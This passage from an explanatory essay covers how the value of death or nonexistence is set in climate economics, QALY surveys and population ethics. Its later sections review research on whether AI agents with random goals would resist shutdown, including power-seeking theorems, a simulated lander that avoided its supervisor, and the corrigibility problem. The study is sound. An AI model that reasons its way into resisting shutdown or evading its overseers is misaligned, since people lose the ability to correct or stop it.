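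In practice the spread has to be estimated from limited data, and there is always some chance that the true spread is much larger than the estimate. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which has a fat tail, so the probability of an extreme fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The benefit of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with the size of the fall. This growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, which makes the average benefit infinite. With ten degrees of freedom and η at 2, moving from Y = −10 to Y = −50 makes the outcome about 50 million times less likely but multiplies the benefit by more than 10^34. More data can mean that the exponential growth dominates only at larger falls, but no finite amount of data can make the average finite.

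At Y = −10, someone who consumes $40,000 a year today would consume $1.82 a year. Everyone would have starved long before consumption reached the part of the tail that makes the average infinite. The utility function −1/c has no separate value for death, so utility keeps falling without limit as consumption approaches zero, which in effect assigns extinction a utility of minus infinity.

Weitzman deals with this by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, D, which he says stands for "death". With η at 2, utility becomes

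u(C) = 1/D − 1/C

This is the function that Hall and Jones use, with b equal to 1/D. Weitzman chooses D using a parameter λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of death. If today's consumption is 1, λ = b − 1, so D = 1/(1 + λ). Based on the value of an individual life, λ would be about 100. Weitzman thinks it is presumably much higher for civilisation, or for all life on Earth, but he doesn't claim to know the figure. His theorem states that the value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, however much data there is.

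We can work out what λ implies for a disaster that would kill everyone with probability q. People would give up a share w of their consumption to prevent it, where the utility of paying and being safe equals the expected utility of not paying:

b − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)(b − 1)

Solving this gives w = qλ/(1 + qλ). The table uses a q of 0.5%.

| λ | D, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption people would pay |
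|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The third row is Weitzman's own example. Every row has the same probability of disaster, and only the value of death changes. He concluded that economists' long dispute about how to discount the distant future might matter less than how they treat catastrophes.

Weitzman estimated very roughly, from 22 climate studies and some further assumptions about feedbacks, that there was a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. Economic models of the time gave such outcomes little weight. Many multiplied consumption by 1/(1 + a·T²), where T is the warming and a is a constant fitted to the damage expected at 2 or 3°C. If 2.5°C of warming costs 2% of consumption, this formula gives a loss of 57% at 20°C. Weitzman preferred an exponential formula, which fits the 2%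 loss equally well but gives a loss of 73% at 20°C. Neither formula brings consumption anywhere near a D of 1%, so a model that relies on either can be run without specifying how bad extinction would be.

### Objections and replies

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover many real risks. He developed this criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

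A fat tail alone doesn't produce the infinity. Nordhaus considers a distribution in which the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite whenever k + 2 − η is positive. If η is 2, that holds for any positive k, and the expected benefit of an extra unit of consumption is also finite if k is above 1. Weitzman gets an infinite answer because his tail is fat in the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapse much more likely.

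Nordhaus also rejects the idea that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under the unlimited utility function, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). He suggests treating such a catastrophe as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

Weitzman had already done this by introducing D. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he replied that the infinity is easy to replace with a finite number, but that this number depends on how the modeller cuts off the tail. The table supports his point, since increasing λ from 100 to 1,000 raises the answer from 33% to 83%, and no experiment could establish which λ is right. He added that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his own climate models, so if those functions give unreasonable results at extremes,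 his models are in doubt as well.

The critique of policy seems to me the more damaging one. Nordhaus points out that the theorem gives the expected loss from a risk but doesn't include a decision. If no available policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, their badness has no bearing on what we should do, even if it makes expected utility minus infinity. Likewise, cutting emissions may make the worst climate outcomes less likely without ruling them out, and if extinction is infinitely bad, expected utility is still minus infinity. The policies then have the same expected utility, like the doctor's three medicines. A finite floor on utility would allow them to be ranked, but the theorem doesn't determine where to set that floor.

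They also disagreed about the evidence. Nordhaus argued that the climates of the distant past set a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on how sensitive temperatures are to greenhouse gases. He also examined two databases of historical collapses in consumption and found that the tail did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply. But those records cover wars and depressions that people survived and could not include an extinction, so they are weak evidence about the part of the tail that matters most here.

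Weitzman argued that we can't rely on waiting to learn how bad climate change is and then correcting course, because the climate responds too slowly. By his figures, about 35% of any carbon dioxide we add to the atmosphere is still there after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000.

Weitzman lists about half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems, though he considers climate change the most worrying. Suppose there were six independent dangers, each with a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, and λ were 1,000. People would pay 83% of their consumption to remove any one of them, but only 97% to remove all six. After paying to remove the first, they would have a sixth of their consumption left and would give up only 45% of that to remove the second. A large enough λ can therefore justify almost any single project considered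 alone, so analysts setting a budget have to compare the projects with one another.

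## What could fix the value of nonexistence

Weitzman had no firm figure for the end of civilisation, because nobody makes choices that would reveal one. People do make choices about their own deaths, and a programmer can watch what an agent does when it can stop. Such choices are the obvious evidence about what B should be, but they can't show that a baseline is correct. They also have no bearing on the value of never having lived, because only an agent that already exists can make them.

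### Choosing between going on and stopping

Suppose we offer an agent a choice between a constant reward per step forever and an immediate end, and vary the reward until the agent is indifferent. Dividing that reward by 1−γ gives B. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the agent continues for any reward above 0.5 and stops for any reward below it, B is 5.

A single choice only narrows B to a range. In the earlier example, an agent that picks risky over both safe and exit must have a B between 4.44 and 15. If all of an agent's options end at the same time, its choices provide no information about B.

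The method also places B only on the agent's own scale. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, a paper on health utilities, imagines two people, Rachel and Ross, who each give being dead a utility of 0. The two zeros belong to separate scales, so they don't show that Rachel and Ross would lose equally by dying.

If a designer has fixed an agent's choices, the test only recovers the value the designer assigned to nonexistence, or a default nobody thought about. The simulated lander avoided its supervisor because its code counted no reward after a stop, which is no reason to think stopping was bad for the lander. Human preferences have causes too, but people can reflect on and revise them, so their choices are better evidence of what is good for them.

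### The quality-adjusted life year

Health economists have applied this method to whole populations. They measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by a weight for the patient's health. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, so ten years in a state with a weight of 0.6 count as 6 QALYs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra QALYs it brings.

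Analysts often calculate QALYs with a cohort model, in which a simulated group of patients moves between states such as "stable", "worse" and "dead" at regular intervals. "Dead" is an absorbing state. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* points out that giving it a weight of 0 is convenient because the analyst doesn't have to add up an endless stream of utility from being dead. If the weight were −0.1 a year and there were no discounting, every patient's total would be minus infinity. With discounting at 3.5% a year, each death would subtract about 3 QALYs, valued at the time of death.

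The weights come from surveys of the public. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In the time trade-off method, an interviewer first asks whether the respondent would rather die immediately or live for ten years in a given state. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, calls this the sorting question. It directly tests whether the respondent places the state above or below the break-even point. If the respondent prefers the ten years, the interviewer looks for the number of years in full health, x, that the respondent considers equally good. The state's weight is then x/10.

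The answer to the sorting question may depend on its ten-year duration. Someone might put up with a painful state for a month but prefer death to a decade of it. The QALY model can't represent this preference because it gives each year in a state the same weight, so the total has the same sign for any duration.

### States worse than dead

If the respondent prefers immediate death, the interviewer has to change the question, since nobody can live for a negative number of years. The older procedure, which *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes, compares immediate death with 10 − x years in the bad state followed by x years in full health. When the two are equally good,

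(10 − x)·v + x = 0

so the state's weight v is −x/(10 − x). If it takes five years of full health to make up for five years in the state, v is −1. The Canadian interviewers worked in steps of three months, so the largest possible x was 9.75 and the lowest possible weight was −9.75/0.25 = −39. At that weight, three months in the state cancel out almost ten years of full health.

One such answer can outweigh dozens of others, so researchers have usually compressed the negative weights. The Canadian researchers replaced each one with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975. This formula simplifies to −x/10, so the result is always above −1. They also tried a linear transformation. Dividing every negative weight by 39, for instance, makes the lowest one −1. *Population preference values for health states*, a British study of leukaemia, replaced every weight below −1 with −1.

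Suppose ten people rate the same state. Six give it a weight of 0.4, three give answers that imply a weight of −1, and one gives the most extreme answer possible.

| Treatment of negative weights | Three respondents | Most extreme respondent | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −1 | −39 | −3.96 |
| Cut off at −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.16 |
| Replaced by v/(1 − v) | −0.5 | −0.975 | −0.01 |
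| Divided by 39 | −0.03 | −1 | 0.13 |

The same answers can put the state far below dead, slightly below it or above it. Compression also makes the weights inconsistent with the choices they came from. The three people in the middle were indifferent between immediate death and five years in the state followed by five in full health. With a weight of −0.5, the second option is worth 2.5 QALYs, although they said it was no better than death.

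A newer procedure gives respondents more time to trade. They compare x years in full health with ten years in full health followed by ten years in the bad state. When the two seem equally good, x = 10 + 10v, so the weight v is (x − 10)/10. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, using extra time for every state caused serious framing effects and inconsistent answers. The composite method therefore keeps the original question for states better than dead and adds time only for the others. It needs no compression afterwards, but the researchers still choose the floor, because a respondent who gives up all twenty years reaches −1 and can't express a lower value.

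The negative answers can also look odd when averaged. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, suggest that the average negative weight hardly changes as states get more severe because respondents have different thresholds at which a state becomes worse than dead. Suppose one of ten respondents gives a bad state −0.6 and the rest give it positive weights. For a more severe state, that person says −0.8 and three others now say −0.2. All four think the second state is worse, but the average of the negative answers has risen from −0.6 to −0.35, so an analyst who looks only at those answers will miss the change.

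### How the zero affects which treatments pass

England is changing the weights it gives to EQ-5D health states. The average state has a weight of 0.137 in the old set, which came from fieldwork in 1993, and 0.322 in the new set, which is based on interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023. The weight of the worst state changed little, from −0.594 to −0.567, and dead is still set at 0. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) reports that NICE confirmed the switch on 27 August 2026.

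Raising the weight of a poor health state makes it more valuable to keep people alive in that state and less valuable to cure them of it. If the weight goes from 0.3 to 0.5, an extra year in the state is worth 0.5 QALYs instead of 0.3, but replacing a year in the state with a year of full health gains 0.5 instead of 0.7.

*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) applied the new weights to 39 past NICE decisions. The estimated gain from cancer treatments, which mostly extend life, rose by an average of 12.5%. For treatments that improved quality of life without extending it, the gain fell by 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. A change in attitudes to death can't explain all of these changes, because the new weights also come from a questionnaire with five levels of severity instead of three, and from different valuation and statistical methods.

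However, *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, a study from Ireland, found that beliefs can play a significant role in where people place "dead" on the scale. This is a problem for the sorting question, because someone who thinks it wrong to choose death may refuse to choose it however bad the alternative. The survey then records their view about choosing death as a view about the state of health. The Irish researchers also warn against using one country's weights in another, or using old weights after beliefs have changed.

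In *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?*, Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2024) argue that economists should stop anchoring health state values at dead and that other states would make better anchors. They argue that neither measurement theory nor the calculation of QALY gains requires anchoring at dead, and that the negative weights it produces cause fundamental measurement problems. *A Norwegian 15D value algorithm* defends comparing the worst health state with being dead, because this gives the scale the clearly defined zero that the QALY model needs.

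Sampson et al. are right that utility theory doesn't single out any state as the zero. The value of being dead also cancels when two treatments lead to equally long lives, because the gain is the number of years multiplied by the difference in weights. But if one treatment adds three years of life, adding an offset of 0.1 to every living weight while leaving dead at 0 increases that treatment's advantage by 0.3 QALYs. An analyst who sets the worst health state at 0 and counts nothing after death therefore treats death as being as bad as that state.

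The same difficulty would arise with the ICECAP questionnaires, which measure people's capabilities, such as their independence, on a scale from none to full. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* acknowledges that it is unclear where death would fall on this scale. Comparing two living people doesn't require an answer, but multiplying the scores by years of life would. Researchers can leave death out of the interviews, but comparing longer lives with better ones still requires deciding how to trade length against quality.

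### Whether existing can be better than never existing

All these surveys concern people who are already alive. The philosopher John Broome argues that their comparison can't be extended to never having existed. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, nobody would have existed for it to be worse for. Broome concludes that a "life worth living" can only mean a life worth continuing.

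Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, think this argument goes wrong in the step from "is worse" to "would have been worse". The claim that one state is better for someone than another relates the two states and the person. States are abstract, so we can refer to one that never came about, but the person exists only if she lives. In the actual world, where she is alive, all three are present, so her life can be better for her than never existing. In a world without her, the person is missing, so the relation doesn't hold. Similarly, someone can prefer this world to one in which she was never born, though she would have no preference in that other world.

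Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain "better for" by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about one person. The angel would prefer a good life for that person over no life, and no life over a miserable one. This ranking doesn't require assigning a level of well-being to someone who never exists. Melinda Roberts has proposed that such a person has a well-being of zero, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that nobody can have any level of well-being, including zero, without existing.

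Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, agree on that point but also hold that never existing can be worse than living, even for a person who never exists. Their example is a son whom Admiral Nelson might have had if he had survived Trafalgar. We can describe this son and the great life he would have had, and they find it no more mysterious to say that never being born is worse for him than to say that never marrying is worse for the Pope. Their view requires only a level of well-being at which living is as good for the person as never existing.

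One objection to the guardian-angel view is that it makes the truth of a comparison change when it shouldn't. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be awful. While they are deciding, it seems true that not existing would be better for the child, but on this view it is no longer true once they have irrevocably decided against having the child. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that this criticism misreads an earlier version of their view, which they have since reworded to refer to the angel's preferences instead of its choices. They add that if "persons" include people who never live, persons must be abstract objects, which have no bodies and can't be happy or sad.

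The couple should do the same thing on both views, and on both a living person can be glad, for her own sake, that she was born. The larger disagreement is with Broome, and it matters most to people who think one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a choice between two futures, one with excellent lives and one with hellish lives for an equal number of entirely different people. Neither future affects anyone already alive. If existence can't be compared with nonexistence, neither future is better for anyone, so by this principle the first isn't better. Broome avoids that result by rejecting the principle and judging the two futures from the point of view of the world as a whole.

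Well-being may also be too narrow a basis for the comparison. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a man whose life has been mostly struggle and suffering, but who has treated others well and faced adversity bravely. He could reasonably feel insulted if a neighbour told him that his life wasn't worth living.

### Neutral and critical levels

Someone deciding whether to add people to the world needs a utility level to judge their lives against, even if it makes no sense to ask whether existing is better for a person than never existing. *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) uses two such levels. A life at the neutral level is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences, and by convention it has a lifetime utility of 0. The critical level, α, is a moral judgement about the lifetime utility at which adding a person makes the world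 neither better nor worse, provided nobody else is affected.

Critical-level utilitarianism values a population by adding up u − α for everyone who ever lives, where u is a person's lifetime utility and α is the critical level. Under this formula, 10 people with a utility of 5 each have a total value of 50 − 10α, and 30 people with a utility of 2 each have a total value of 60 − 30α. The larger population is therefore better if α is below 0.5, and the smaller one is better if α is above 0.5.

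| Critical level | 10 people at 5 | 30 people at 2 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | The larger |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 | Equally good |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | The smaller |

This is the offset problem with the number of lives in place of the length of a life. Subtracting α from each person lowers a population's value by α times its size, just as subtracting c from each step of an undiscounted life lowers its total by c times its length. Raising α can never switch the better choice from a smaller population to a larger one, and it doesn't affect the choice between populations of the same size. Since nobody discounts the utility of the tenth person relative to the first, α corresponds to the break-even reward, not to B.

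A planner could change the ranking by accident. If they renumbered the well-being scale so that a neutral life scored −1 instead of 0, but still added up the scores, the totals would be 40 and 30. Blackorby and his co-authors warn that anyone who moves the neutral level must also adjust the formula.

A positive critical level doesn't imply that people below it would be better off dead, or that the world would be better if they died. Blackorby and colleagues show this with a critical level of 2 and two people whose lifetime utilities are 4 and 1. The value of this population is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If the second person died early and their lifetime utility fell to 0 as a result, the population's value would fall to 0, because someone who has lived still counts. But if the second person hadn't yet been conceived, the value would be 2 without them, so it would be better not to create them.

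This result depends on using lifetime utility. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001) points out that such principles can recommend killing people whose lives are worth living if they are applied to one period at a time. For example, a principle that ranks each period by the average well-being of those alive would favour painlessly killing anyone below the average if nobody else was affected.

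### Objections to zero and to a positive level

If the critical level is zero, then for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of barely worthwhile lives is better. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. For example, just over 5,000 people with a welfare of 0.01 each have a higher total than 10 people with a welfare of 5 each.

Ceasing to rank populations by total well-being isn't enough to escape the repugnant conclusion. If adding a life above neutral always improves the world, then adding 5,000 people at 0.01 to the 10 people at 5 is an improvement. Sharing the well-being equally would leave everyone at just under 0.02, which is no worse if equality with the same total is at least as good. Raising everyone to exactly 0.02 is a further improvement. So the 5,010 people at 0.02 are better than the original 10 at 5, and the argument works for any starting population.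 Blackorby and his co-authors respond by denying that adding a worthwhile life always improves the world, which means that some critical levels must be positive.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think a good life is better for the person than never existing. If an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is always better, then adding the 5,000 people must be an improvement, so they have to resist the first step in another way. They suggest that benefiting someone by creating them may not always matter as much morally as benefiting a person who exists anyway, though they admit they can't explain why.

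A positive critical level also has an unwelcome result, which Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 30. One person with a lifetime utility of −30 contributes −60, while four people with utilities of 10 contribute −80 in total. A world with only the one miserable person is then better than a world with only the other four, even though all four have lives worth living.

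The 2001 paper proves that no principle can avoid both conclusions while meeting a short list of other conditions. One condition is that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on how well off unaffected people are. Dropping this condition allows a principle that uses a critical level only when average utility is high enough. The paper tests this on a parent who can spend resources either on a disabled child or on having a second child. The parent's utility would be 6 either way. The disabled child would have a utility of 5 with the resources and 0 without them, and the second child, if born, would have 6.

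The answer depends on the lifetime utility of Euclid, the ancient Greek mathematician. With a critical level of 2, if Euclid's lifetime utility was 10, helping the first child is better, with a value of 15 against 14 for having the second child. (The paper prints 18 instead of 14 for the second child, which must be a slip, since it also says that the one-child option is better.) If his lifetime utility was −14, having the second child is better, with a value of −3 against −4. Blackorby and his co-authors find this dependence less acceptable than the sadistic conclusion, so they defend a fixed positive critical level.

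Broome objected that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify, and he reported a common intuition that adding a person is neutral over a range of well-being. One response is to replace α with an interval and rank two populations of different sizes only if every critical level in the interval supports the ranking. If the interval runs from 0 to 1, the 10 people at 5 and the 30 people at 2 can't be ranked, because the ranking reverses at 0.5. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) shows that common versions of this theory differ at the ends of the interval. Under one version, adding a person at exactly 1 improves the world, while under another, the worlds with and without that person can't be compared.

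## Whether a randomly chosen utility function favours survival

Surveys can estimate the utility people assign to death by asking them, but researchers who worry about future AI systems want to predict how an agent will treat its own shutdown before anyone knows its goals. Many of them argue that the goals hardly matter to this prediction, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running.

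### The argument from unfinished work

Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Nick Bostrom later included it in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals. Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) states that a destroyed system makes no further progress toward almost any objective.

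Making no further progress is not always the worst result for an agent. If its utility is the number of cups of coffee it delivers, it can't do worse than deliver no more cups, so staying on can only help and the argument for survival works. If its utility is minus the number of cups it spills, being off guarantees no more spills, and the agent can't do better than that.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that an agent's goal favours continuing only if continuing is worth more than stopping. Continuing may not be worth more if, for example, the task is complete or another system can take over.

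An agent can also stay on too long even when its purpose is to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a learner that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. It may then stay on to keep collecting reward for those steps.

### One way to be off and n ways to be on

Suppose an agent can either switch off or stay on and bring about any one of n outcomes. We don't know its goals, so we draw a utility for each of the n outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. The chance that switching off is best then depends on how we set the utility of being off.

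If we draw the utility of being off from the same distribution as the utilities of the n other outcomes, all n + 1 outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so the chance that being off is best is 1/(n + 1). If we fix the utility of being off instead, let q be the probability that a random outcome is worse than being off. All n outcomes have to be worse for being off to be best, so the chance is q^n. If the fixed utility is at the midpoint of a symmetric distribution, q is 1/2 and the chance is 2^−n.

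| Utility of being off | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midpoint | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| Drawn like the others | 50% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| Better than 90% of outcomes | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| Top of the range | 100% | 100% | 100% |

We are equally ignorant of the agent's other goals in every row of the table, yet the chance that it prefers to switch off ranges from 0 to 1. That chance is higher when the utility of being off is drawn at random than when it is fixed at the midpoint of the range, because a random draw sometimes lands near the top. With 20 alternatives, being off must be better than 96.6% of outcomes to have an even chance of being the best option.

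The figure of 1/(n + 1) holds even if the utilities aren't independent, as long as swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals and the agent breaks ties at random. The figure of 2^−n requires independence. For example, if every agent that likes one of the n outcomes likes all of them equally, the chance is 1/2 however large n is.

Both figures assume that an agent that stays on can choose its favourite outcome. If it instead gets one of the n outcomes at random, and the distribution is symmetric, switching off is better half the time in both cases.

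### Shutdown as one state among many

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat being off like any other outcome. In their model, shutdown is an absorbing state with its own reward R at every step, so B is R/(1−γ). R can be as high as any other state's reward. If all rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down earns an average of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states earns an average of 2/3.

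In their example, the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, which it can't leave. In the right-hand room it can settle in either of two states. In the left-hand room it can settle in one state, or alternate between that state and another. Suppose the agent maximises its long-run average reward, and the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best for about 24% of reward functions, close to the 25% that the simple model gives for three alternatives to shutdown. Fixing the shutdown reward at 1/2 would lower this to about 9%, and fixing it at 0 would lower it to zero.

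The theorem doesn't need a probability distribution. Any list of rewards can be assigned to the states in various ways. Whenever an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could settle makes settling there better than shutting down. So at least as many assignments favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect this result, because the shutdown state gets the constant too.

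The theorem covers any state where the agent could settle, so an average-reward maximiser also tends not to stay forever at one particular spot in a room. It can still pass through that spot, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man, where one move leads straight to death and the others leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes open. For most reward functions, the agent should avoid dying immediately. Some of those other outcomes may also be deaths, because each final position shown at "game over" counts as a separate state. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent would try to live as long as possible.

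They also caution that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and an agent that has found the best policy. It doesn't account for how likely a designer is to pick each assignment of rewards, and some designers set the value of shutdown on purpose.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reverses the count by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most assignments of rewards favour going there. Anyone who trusts the count should then conclude that we can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might value all those states about equally, and so treat Dreamland much like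 a single shutdown state. But then the number of states in a place is little help in predicting whether an agent will go there.

The simple model has the same weakness. If we split being off into 95 outcomes and draw a separate utility for each, the chance that one of them beats all five "on" outcomes rises from 16.7% to 95%. If we instead fix the utility of being off at the midpoint, the chance stays at 3.1% however many outcomes we split it into. Thorstad's objection therefore applies to arguments that count states, but not to an argument that gives being off a fixed utility.

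### A shutdown reward that comes only once

Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines whether the result still holds after training. Training shapes what the agent does in familiar situations, but many goals can explain the same behaviour. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that reached it might have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

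In one model, an agent is equally likely to acquire any of the goals that fit its training. It then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue. None of the states ahead, including shutdown, appeared in training, so swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If continuing lets the agent keep returning to n of these states, and it discounts future rewards weakly enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

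That leaves at most 1/(n + 1) for shutdown, the same figure as in the simple model, but here shutdown gives its reward only once, while the other states give theirs on every visit. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can go directly to any of five other states and stay there. Staying in a state is worth 100 times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than 100 times each of the others. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of this is about 1 in 60 billion.

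Subtracting 1 from every reward, including the one-time reward for shutdown, raises the chance that shutdown is best to 97.5%, because the agent loses 1 at every step if it stays on but only once if it shuts down. The same shift turned AIXI from avoiding death to seeking it, but it would have no effect in the model of Turner and colleagues, where the shutdown reward also repeats forever.

Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among several simplifying assumptions, but the direction of their result depends on this one. Their argument also assumes that shutdown did not occur in training. If the agent had learned to shut down in some situations, swapping the shutdown reward with another could produce a goal that no longer fits the agent's past behaviour.

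### Survival without control

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws goals at random, but finds that the odds of the agent preferring survival are no better than even. He draws each possible world's utility independently, from distributions that are all symmetric around the same mean. For any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one kills it. The simple model gives the same result when an agent that stays on can't choose what happens next.

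With more than two acts, the chances can differ. Gallow proves that each of n acts has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being the best. With one way of switching off and five ways of staying on, the minimum is 1/32, the 3.1% in the table. The chance of switching off gets close to this minimum when its expected utility is almost certain to be near the mean, which is nearly the same as fixing it at the midpoint. The chance can't exceed 1/2, because the best act must beat each alternative.

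Where the chance falls between these limits depends on how predictable each act's results are. The expected utility of an act with uncertain results is an average over many worlds, so it is usually close to the mean and seldom the highest. Suppose switching off leads to one known world, while each of the five other acts could lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability. If utilities are normally distributed, switching off is best about 45% of the time. Gallow points out that staying alive may leave more to chance than dying if the agent is highly novel and disruptive.

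He does find a bias towards keeping options open. In one example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait. With ten prizes, nine of the ten plans that end in a prize begin by waiting, so an agent with random goals will probably wait.

The option that leaves an agent more choices can also be the more dangerous one. In another example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan and sticks to it will probably play. In a reply to critics, Gallow added that plans with many later choices tend to leave more to chance, which makes an agent less likely to choose them. He didn't know which of the two biases would be stronger.

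Gallow and Turner's group both let the value of being off vary at random, but they differ over what an agent gains by staying on. Survival is usually better if the agent can choose among many lasting outcomes, but it has little or no advantage if the agent mostly faces an unpredictable future.

### An agent that could do nothing

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, values death relative to what the agent could get by surviving. In his model, agents care about how the world turns out. An agent can't affect that once it is dead, so death gives it a single lottery over outcomes. It could get roughly the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Survival is then never worse than death, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it.

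Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each with probability 1/3 if the agent dies, and a surviving agent can move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent's utilities for these outcomes are 0, 0.5 and 1, death is worth 0.5 and survival 0.6. If they are 0.9, 0.95 and 1, death is worth 0.95 and survival 0.96. Both agents prefer to survive, even though the second values death almost as much as its best outcome. But the second would give up at most 0.01 of expected utility to stay alive, so it has only a weak reason to resist shutdown.

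Tarsney acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat idealised. Doing nothing may be worse than death if the agent loses utility for every step it runs, or if its mere presence leads people to act against it. An agent may also care about whether it is running, apart from any effect on the world. In any of these cases, the utility it assigns to death can be higher than anything it could get by continuing to run.

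### Where the goals come from

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the value of being off. Tarsney assumes only that a random utility function favours no outcome in advance, rules nothing out and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that these assumptions don't always determine which of two options an agent is more likely to choose.

For example, suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others gets 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. To predict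 the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn anything about the goals an agent is likely to have by rearranging the ones it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the two numbers swapped, he would prefer robbing her, and adding blackmail and murder creates many more arrangements that favour crime. The existence of these arrangements doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but training may have been very unlikely to produce them.

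Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection by considering only goals that fit the agent's training. They still assume that all of those goals are equally likely, which their proof does not support. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that survival can help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. An agent that could deliver more coffee by staying on might care more about obeying an instruction to stop than about delivering the coffee.

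Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have anything like random goals. He argues that precise probabilities matter less when the stakes are this high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. He thinks it would be more useful to know how often such an agent would seek power when success was unlikely and failure would leave it much worse off. That depends on how much the agent stands to lose, which in turn depends on what it would get if it accepted shutdown.

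## Setting the value of shutdown so that an agent does not care about it

A designer can set the utility an agent receives for accepting shutdown. If this is lower than the utility the agent expects from continuing to run, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if it is higher, the agent has a reason to cause it. Either way, the agent may work against the people who are supposed to control it, so some researchers have tried to make agents indifferent to shutdown.

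Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the problem for an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would lead the agent to do five things:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- make no effort to prevent a press
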